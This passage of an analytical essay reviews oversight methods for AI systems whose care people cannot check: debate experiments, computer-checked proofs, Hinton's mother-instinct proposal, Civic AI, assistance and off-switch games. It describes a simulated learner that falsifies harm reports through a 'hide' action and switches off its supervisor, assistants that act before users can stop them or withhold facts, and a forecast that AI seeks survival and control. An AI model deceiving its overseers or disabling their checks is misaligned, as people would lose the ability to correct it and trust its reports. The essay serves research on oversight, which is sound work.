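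*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses the question of whether a number is prime as an example. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. She says that no number from 2 to 10 divides it, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 92, where she can stop because the square root of 8,633 is just under 93. Only her claim about the range that contains 89 is false, and Bob can find it by trying every number. If the number were 600 digits long, Alice and Bob might both be unable to find a factor. But quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding any factors, so Bob could know that one of Alice's claims was false without knowing which.

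Arguments about practical matters can have the same fault. Suppose Alice defends a medical plan in 1,000 steps, and Bob thinks that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Bob has good reason to doubt the plan. But any step he challenges will almost certainly be correct, and a judge who watches him lose the challenge will probably trust the plan.

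In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the false step to show that an argument is weak. Alice, the prover, divides the problem into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice can win only by showing that one of his probabilities is wrong, which she can't do if she doesn't know which step is false either. Bob can then say 99.9% for every step, and the judge still learns that the argument as a whole is weak.

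The method's mathematical guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions do not depend on tiny differences in these probabilities. If each of the 1,000 steps had a 99.99% chance of being right instead of 99.9%, the chance that they all were would be 90% instead of 37%, and a judge could hardly tell the two cases apart by checking a few steps. An honest system would need an argument in which several lines of evidence support the conclusion, so that one mistake does not ruin it, but some true claims may have no such argument.

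The same three researchers had dealt with a related problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The original scheme could require the honest debater to do an exponential amount of computation. The researchers designed debates that the honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even against an opponent who can do exponentially more.

### Human and AI judges

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, as in Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). It helped less reliably when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A patient would be closer to the second situation if an AI system had read the same test results as he had but understood them far better.

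Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model, each argued for one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. In consultancy, one copy argued for either the true or the false statement, and the judge could question it.

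Across all the conditions, 507 non-experts acted as judges. They chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The researchers made sure that roughly half of them began with a false belief about the general subject. The researchers also ran debates with AI judges.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
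| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate made people significantly more accurate. Consultancy made them more confident but not significantly more accurate, so they would have been better off without it.

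The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below chance. Tossing coins would have raised its accuracy to about 50%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 coin tosses would give at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. But the low starting score probably reflected real misconceptions, and debate corrected far more beliefs than it made wrong.

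Even at face value, 57.6% means that the judges were wrong about two times in five. If a judge is right that often about both good and bad work, one approval multiplies the odds that the work is good by 0.576 ÷ 0.424, or 1.36. The competent recipient's approval in the earlier example multiplied them by 4.5. About five of these judges, all approving independently, would provide as much evidence as that recipient. That is far fewer than the 25 weak recipients needed in that example, but an AI system that knew what people tend to get wrong could mislead all five in the same way.

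Voting made judgments somewhat more accurate. Carro and colleagues took the choices people had made after reading debates and combined them into group decisions, giving confident people more weight. The group decisions were right 65.3% of the time, the highest accuracy in the human experiments. But the groups included people from another condition, and individuals in the combined sample were already right 61.3% of the time, so voting itself probably added only about four percentage points. Letting people discuss the debate for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy.

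People's confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether their judgements were right. When they rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time. A developer could use only these judgements, but they made up just 27.6% of the total.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). They base their suggestion on the final score, which was almost the same as when the question matched the debate. But the data are compatible with a difference between those two scores of 15 points in one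 direction or 13 in the other, so it remains unclear whether the benefit carries over.

Most of the AI judges began with high scores, probably because the facts were in their training data, so they had little to learn from debate. GPT-5.2 still improved, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell to about the level of guessing. These models are all old, and stronger judges may do better. Replacing people with AI judges is still risky because debate can make a judge worse and some AI judges do not notice when somebody has swapped their choices.

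Judges in panels of identical AIs were also more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one when they were alone in holding it. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs and had them discuss a debate in groups of three. A copy that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that was alone in having the wrong answer. In mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five different models, those in the minority gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. The models in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

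### Verdicts as a training signal

A developer can train an AI system on judges' verdicts, just as it can on ratings. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker AI judge reach more accurate verdicts. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers could check the verdict automatically. For comparison, they had the proposer defend its answer without a critic.

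In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The judges in these pairings approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critics in those pairings were about as bad as the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise the critics' objections instead of checking them.

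Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. For tasks like these, a developer may not need a full debate. But Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the verdicts, and debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors during training.

A few errors by a judge may cause many more errors in a system that learns from the judge's verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematical model in which debaters discover the truth only through those verdicts. They proved that on some problems the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but makes mistakes in proportion to d × k if the judge errs k times. If d is 10, a judge who errs in one debate in 1,000 could leave the learner wrong about once in 100. This is a worst case, and the effect may be smaller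 in practice. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, good methods can bring the learner's error rate down to roughly the share of labels that are wrong.

Lechner and colleagues also found problems that debaters could never learn as opponents but could learn with few mistakes by cooperating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AI models that disagree look for the particular claim or step that divides them, and either may adopt the other's answer. A weaker AI judge then gives the final answer. On expert-level exam questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

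When the two models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the result depends mainly on the models. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models broadly follow instructions and reason reliably. Similarly, a patient whose two doctors agree should be reassured only if he already has some reason to think they are not both misleading him.

The gap in ability between the judge and the system also matters. Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games, including a search for hidden faults in computer code. The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. At any given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but success in all of them fell as the supervised system became stronger.

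Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which each AI system supervises a slightly stronger one. This keeps each gap in ability small, but the chance of failure grows with each step. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

Accurate verdicts would also be only part of a case for trusting a system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that debate training could prevent an AI system from sabotaging research inside an AI company. The argument requires that the system has become good at debating, that being good at debating implies it is mostly honest, that it stays honest while people use it, and that the setting tolerates some mistakes. The last condition is harder to meet in medical care, where one wrong prescription can kill a patient, than in a research laboratory,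 where an experiment that gave a false result can be repeated.

### Proofs that a computer checks

For mathematics, developers can replace the fallible judge with a computer program. People or AI systems can write proofs in the programming language Lean so precisely that a computer can check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, describes a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic produced. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, but a machine with 96 processor cores could check the proof without anybody reading all of it.

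On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42% in *On mass-produced math*.

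Somebody still has to check that the computer has proved the right theorem. Xena gives code that looks like a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be harder to notice, because Lean would accept the proof.

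For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

An expert in Lean can usually read a theorem's statement and tell whether it is the right one. But the AI company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A person doesn't have to follow the proof, but must understand those definitions to know what it proves.

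### Correct answers and good care

A proof checker such as Lean can show whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth having. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, an association of professional mathematicians criticised OpenAI's release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for this work. That complaint did not depend on finding an error in the proofs, and checking them in Lean could not have resolved it.

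People who welcome the technology make a similar distinction. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are sympathetic to translating all of mathematics into a form that computers can check. But they warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage, which could occur even if every proof was valid.

Care can likewise be correct without serving the person well. A dentist can perfectly fill a patient's healthy tooth, and the widower's assistant may pay every bill correctly to the penny. A judge who checked only the filling or the bills would approve. To find out whether the patient and the widower were well served, the judge would have to ask whether they needed this help and what they could have had instead.

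How much a debate helps therefore depends on the question. Suppose a man asks an AI system which of two drugs will lower his blood pressure more. Two debaters argue about it, saying only true things, and he correctly decides that it is the first. But nobody mentioned his gardening, which matters more to him than a slightly lower reading, and the first drug makes him too dizzy to do it.

He could instead ask which drug would be better for him. One debater could then tell him about the dizziness, and he already knows how much he values the garden. The holiday debate was similar, because the debaters knew about passports and the judge could say which destination appealed more. Debate may be most useful to people who depend on care when it gives them the facts they lack and leaves them to judge what they know best. The cared-for would then respond to the care itself, with a better idea of what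 it involves, and no stranger would have to guess his wishes as a proxy judge.

Debate works only if the judge's standard is sound. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could trust debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may hold on to a mistaken moral feeling. The widower's case is hard for a similar reason. One debater might say that he would be more independent if he learned to pay his own bills, and the other that he is happier as he is. Both could be true, and he would have to decide which mattered more. His years with the assistant have already influenced how he would decide, and more debate would not help if the debaters agreed on all the facts.

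## Proposals for AI whose recipients cannot check its care

Most patients who trust a surgeon have never checked her work. They may trust her because she clearly wants them to recover, because earlier patients could complain about her, because she asked them what they wanted, or because they know enough to go elsewhere. Researchers have proposed a counterpart to each of these reasons for AI systems far more capable than the people they serve.

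### A motive to care

Hinton's proposal relies on the carer's motive. According to Fortune (2025), he predicted at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that intelligent AI systems would quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He wants developers to give them something like a mother's instincts, so that they protect people instead of overpowering them. Entrepreneur reports that he called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. It also reports that he did not know how to build such a system.

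Under the proposal, the cared-for need to do very little. A baby controls its mother by crying, and her concern for it makes her find out what is wrong. Hinton thinks today's systems lack that concern. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that their main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tries to build a small version of the proposal. Balogh argues that a machine has to learn to care before it can act as a mother, so a supervising program (the "mother") first raises a learning program (the "child"). Both operate in a simulated world where people become thirsty and ask for water. The child has to serve each request within two steps, but it can also earn a reward by doing its own task. The water may be poisoned, in which case the child can spend a step replacing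 it.

Balogh divides the learner into three parts. The first is a fixed list that scores what happens to the person: 1 for no harm, 0.2 for an unanswered request, and 0 for poisoning. The second is a learned measure that scores each possible action by the worst harm that could follow if the learner then acts as well as it can. The third is a policy that picks the action with the highest reward for the learner from those that score at least 0.5. If none does, the policy has to pick one of the least harmful actions.

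Suppose somebody is thirsty, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Replacing the water scores 1, because the learner can serve clean water on the next step. Giving the poisoned water scores 0. If the learner does its own task, it harms nobody during that step, but the one step left isn't enough to replace the water and serve it, so doing the task scores 0.2. The learner therefore has to replace the water, however much reward it would get from its own task.

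A simpler design would subtract a penalty for harm from the learner's reward. In Balogh's world, a thirsty person's thanks are worth 3 points. With a penalty of 100, the learner would neglect people once the reward for its own task exceeded 103. A limit on which actions the learner may take has no such threshold. In one test, Balogh removed the supervisor after training and raised the reward for the learner's own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at the lowest level possible in that world.

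In another test, which bears directly on people's responses, Balogh gave the learner an action called "hide", which earned a high reward and falsified the report of what happened to the person. A learner whose measure relied on reports hid on almost every step, and somebody was waiting about half the time. It caused 22 times the unavoidable harm, but the reported harm was zero. A learner whose measure relied on the person's actual state did no avoidable harm. This is a strong argument for basing care on outcomes instead of approval, wherever something can observe outcomes reliably.

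However, the guarantees hold only with a correct model of what each action leads to, a list of harms that people have supplied, and a description of every kind of situation that matters. When Balogh allowed two people to be thirsty at once, or restricted the water supply, the old scores permitted harmful actions. The limit also preserves scores that are wrong. If people didn't know that something harmed them, they could not put it on the list.

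It is also hard for people to know whether a large AI system has such a motive. People who cannot tell good care from bad may be just as unable to tell a caring system from one that behaves well only where they can check it. A baby never verifies its mother's love, but human mothers have long raised babies, and nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI. Hinton himself questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Balogh's proofs assume that the learner cannot remove the limit, and do not show that it would choose to keep it.

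A defender can reply that verifying a motive takes less work than verifying every act. Developers could verify it on everyone's behalf, starting while the systems are still weak enough for people to judge. If the motive stays the same as a system becomes more capable, evidence from easy tasks also applies to hard ones. The simulated market for credence goods gives this some support, because telling the experts what to value made them cheat much less. But the researchers had written those instructions themselves, and the experts who disliked inequality still over-treated customers, so a kind motive did not guarantee the right treatment.

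### Communities that can demand repair

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's minister for digital affairs, and Caroline Green, an Oxford researcher on social care, would rely on the people a system affects. Their approach, Civic AI, turns Tronto's phases of care into requirements for AI. *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025) starts from the problem that a chatbot can produce supportive words thousands of times faster than a therapist. Counting those words, or asking people whether they feel better, cannot show whether they are getting care or flattery. Tang and Green think care ethics suits this situation because it assumes that one party is much more powerful than the other. Tang compares the machine to a gardener, who has to work at the speed of the plants.

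The requirement closest to Tronto's "care-receiving" is responsiveness. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes it as a willingness to adjust a system's behaviour in response to community input. In a speech in Oxford, Tang (2026) asked for much more, saying that people harmed by a system must be able to contest the outcome and "force repair", with the help of public logs, citizen-led evaluations, and appeals that have consequences.

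Suppose a city uses an AI system to handle claims after a flood, and the system mistranslates the rules on proof into one language. Under Civic AI, speakers of that language could appeal with one click and get an answer within 48 hours if the case was urgent. The city would pay them to write a translation test. If the system failed the test, the city would pause it and send doubtful cases to bilingual staff. Any later version would have to pass the same test before the city could use it. The complaint would change the system for everybody, whereas a thumbs down is one signal among millions.

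Communities can also set rules in advance. In 2024, many Taiwanese were losing money to fake advertisements in which well-known people appeared to recommend investments. Organisers of an online public discussion texted 200,000 randomly selected people and drew 447 participants by lot to match the population. The participants met in 44 groups of about ten to discuss questions such as who should be liable when a fake causes financial harm. AI systems transcribed the discussions and sorted the arguments but made no decisions. Tang says that 85% supported the main recommendations and the rest could live with them, and that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. Tang advocates the method, and the 94% figure does not separate the effect of the discussions from that of the rules that followed.

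The victims of these scams knew their money was gone, and people know when their flood claims fail. Civic AI looks weakest where nobody notices the harm. If everyone in a community overrates confident advice, people chosen by lottery will too, and nobody will appeal. Tang and Green favour methods that look for agreement between groups who usually disagree, such as attaching a note to a social media post if both sides find it helpful. This filters out partisan opinions but easily lets through mistakes that both sides share.

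AI can increase the number of participants without adding much independent judgement. Tang describes a platform on which people teach an AI agent their views and the agents then deliberate for them. Tang's own AI system took part alongside hundreds of agents, and 85% converged on democratic processes for deciding how AI should behave. But each agent is a proxy for its owner, so if the owners have all missed something, their agents may miss it too.

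Tang's best reply is probably the preference for many small systems over one large one. A school, a clinic and a city might each have its own assistant, which people could inspect and replace. If half the country's clinics used one system for diet advice and half used another, researchers could compare illness rates between them, even if no patient had noticed anything wrong. The comparison would fail if the assistants all ran on the same underlying model under different names.

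### A carer that stays uncertain

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine has to infer it from what the person says and does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the first version, "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", in 2016, and Stuart Russell argued for the idea in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If a man reaches for a cup of coffee, the machine should infer that he wants it and hand it to him. Christian notes that children do something similar from about 18 months, when they help an adult who is trying to open a door with their hands full.

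The approach is attractive because the machine has a reason to ask even if nobody orders it to. Suppose it could change a patient's medication. The change is worth +10 if it is good for him and −10 if it is bad, and the machine is 80% sure that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10, or 6, on average. If the patient always knows whether a change would be good, the machine can ask him and do nothing if he says no. Asking is then worth 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 0, or 8, on average, so the machine does better by waiting for his answer.

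The result is different for the less reliable recipients described earlier. The table uses the same approval rates and assumes the machine always obeys the answer.

| Recipient | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking and obeying | Asking is best if the machine's own confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 6 | 8 | Anything short of certainty |
| Competent | 6 | 6.8 | 18–89% |
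| Weak | 6 | 5.2 | 48–57% |
| Weak, and bad care looks attractive | 6 | 4.9 | Never |

A machine that is 80% sure that a change is good should therefore ask the competent patient but not the weak one, who would refuse 15% of good changes and only 20% of bad ones. The machine could still treat the weak patient's answer as evidence without obeying it. But a refusal would lower its confidence only from 80% to 75%, so it would make the change anyway. An uncertain machine has a reason to ask only if the answer could improve its decision.

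Researchers have found similar results in models where the machine has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion program is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

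| User's system | Old program runs | Modern program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user does best to allow the program on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. This yields −1 or +5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, an average of 1 over the four cases. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running the old program at once and waiting only when it has the modern one. An assistant that perfectly shares the goal of a perfectly rational user will therefore sometimes act before the user can stop it.

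Garber and colleagues also prove that the machine can always wait without loss if the person has all the information it has, and that it never needs to wait if it has all the information the person has. A superhuman system would be close to the second case on many questions. Giving people more information doesn't reliably help, since in some of their examples it made the best assistant wait less often.

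Even an AI assistant that completely shares a person's goal may have a good reason to withhold information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that if a person makes more mistakes when given all the facts, the best assistant may hold some back to make the choice easier. Similarly, a doctor might mention only two of nine possible treatments. This may be kind, but it leaves the patient less able to discover that the doctor is wrong.

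Defenders of assistance games can reply that the machine should ask people about what they know. The patient may know very well whether dizziness would ruin his gardening, even if he is a poor judge of whether the new drug works. In the file example, the user contributed one fact, the version number, without understanding the program. People's answers would matter as long as they knew something about their own lives that the machine did not. The machine would also have some reason to teach them, because better answers help it reach the shared goal. This is a good reply, but it assumes that developers have given the machine the right goal, which people would find as hard to verify as a motive.

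### Care that keeps people capable

The other proposals accept that people may become poor judges and try to rely less on their judgement, or not at all. Some writers on care would prefer AI to protect that judgement. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarises the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that a good carer supports the other person's growing ability to act for themselves and does not aim at a fixed result. Christian similarly argues that true care must include empowering people to care for each other and, where possible, to stop needing care.

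Christian illustrates the alternative with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small rooms and a Machine meets all their needs. When a woman says she feels unwell, an apparatus drops from the ceiling and treats her. The society also kills unusually strong infants at birth because they would long for trees to climb and could never be happy there, so the survivors would presumably report that they are satisfied.

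Stuart Russell fears what he calls "human enfeeblement", in which people lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation and become like passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Rousse thinks people could lose something more basic, the capacity to care about anything. Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that people keep only by using them. These skills are letting unexpected things matter to them, putting a vague concern into words, committing themselves without knowing how things will turn out, and making and keeping promises with others.

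Putting a concern into words matters most for feedback, because a response can't correct a carer until somebody gets from "something is off" to a complaint. Rousse's example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise and organise against something that had long been happening to them at work. If an AI system drafts people's messages and arguments, they may get less practice at putting their concerns into words. If the widower asks his assistant to write a complaint about itself, it will be hard to know how much of the complaint is his, as it was with the facilitators' typing.

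Rousse wants designers to move from "catering" to "caring". A system that caters gives people what they ask for and removes every difficulty. One that cares might help a woman work out why her job makes her unhappy before it offers her a resignation letter. Rousse's paper is a philosophical argument and does not test whether AI weakens these skills or whether a different design would preserve them.

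Care that aims at independence can have drawbacks. A patient with a suspected stroke needs somebody to read the scan immediately, and a lesson on reading scans would be cruel. Even without urgency, a man learning to do his own accounts could have spent that time with his grandchildren. Christian accepts that hospice care cannot aim at independence, though it can still prepare people for an experience of their own. Kittay's daughter would be badly served by a carer whose main goal was to stop being needed.

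Teaching also cannot close a very large gap in ability. After a year of excellent lessons, Hinton's five-year-old still could not manage an inheritance. If AI systems improved faster than people learned, the gap would grow.

However, Rousse's skills do not require people to keep up with the machine. Someone who cannot follow a medical argument can still know what he wants from his remaining years and notice that a promised phone call never came. People could also choose a few abilities to maintain and let the others go, as most have with growing food. Regular periods without the system would keep some of those abilities in use and let the widower find out whether he could pay his bills without it. They would also let researchers find out what the assistant was adding, a comparison METR lost when its programmers became unwilling to work without AI.

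### Refusing help without proving it bad

The proposals need different things from people's responses, and they treat a refusal differently.

| Proposal | What it still needs from people | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Caring motive | Signs of need, and a correct account of harm while people are building the system | Whatever the carer's motive makes of it |
| Civic AI | Harms that somebody notices, and people willing to pursue them | Starts an appeal, or lets people leave |
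| Assistance games | Answers that vary with what is good for them | Counts as evidence, and may be too weak to stop the machine |
| Keeping people capable | Continued practice at judging and choosing | Gives people practice, if the system honours it |

An approval or a complaint corrects a carer only if it is informative, but a refusal can also stop the care directly. If a man closes his account with an AI adviser, its advice to him stops, even if he misjudged the advice or didn't understand it. Kittay gives refusal some of this force, because in her view help that the recipient refuses does not become care, however good it would have been for them.

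In the medication example, if the machine is right that 80% of its changes are good, obeying the weak patient lowers the average result from 6 to 5.2. If only 20% are good, acting without asking gives an average of −6. Obeying the patient case by case improves this only to −4.7, because he approves 80% of the bad changes, while stopping the treatment altogether gives 0. The power to leave is therefore far more valuable than the power to approve each change for somebody who cannot tell good changes from bad ones. But it helps only if he has some reason to leave, such as a warning from a friend, dislike of being managed, or curiosity about how he would do without the treatment.

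Hinton's proposal would leave people with no way out if the AI's motive turned out to be wrong. He wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to TechCentral.ie (2026), because "you can't fire your mother". A carer whom nobody can dismiss has some advantage, since people who can't judge care might fire a good system and keep a flattering one, or a rival might talk them into it. Balogh's limit does not provide a way out, because it covers harm to thirsty people but does not protect the supervisor. When the learner could switch off its supervisor during training, and the thanks for serving people were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task, it switched the supervisor off while still obeying the limit. The model also gives thirsty people no way to decline water, though they can ask for it.

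Assistance games do not guarantee that the user can stop the system either, because the machine waits only when waiting improves the expected result. A developer could require the system to stop whenever the user says so, and accept the loss of some good care. That requirement would be a separate decision to give the user the final say, rather than a consequence of the machine's uncertainty.

Civic AI comes closest to making that decision. Tang includes the freedom to leave among its principles and requires every system to be able to hand over its work, retire or shut down. The handover matters because the freedom to refuse is of little use to someone who cannot live with the consequences. The widower could cancel his assistant today, but his heating might go off next month. If another service or one of his children could take over his accounts in a usable form, he could refuse the assistant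 without first learning to manage them himself.

People cannot individually refuse some kinds of help. One resident cannot opt out of the system that manages a city's water or electricity, and when a parent refuses treatment for a child, it is the child who goes without it. Residents have to refuse a shared system collectively, through a vote or an assembly like Taiwan's. They would not have to prove that the system was managing the water badly, but they would need someone else who could manage it.
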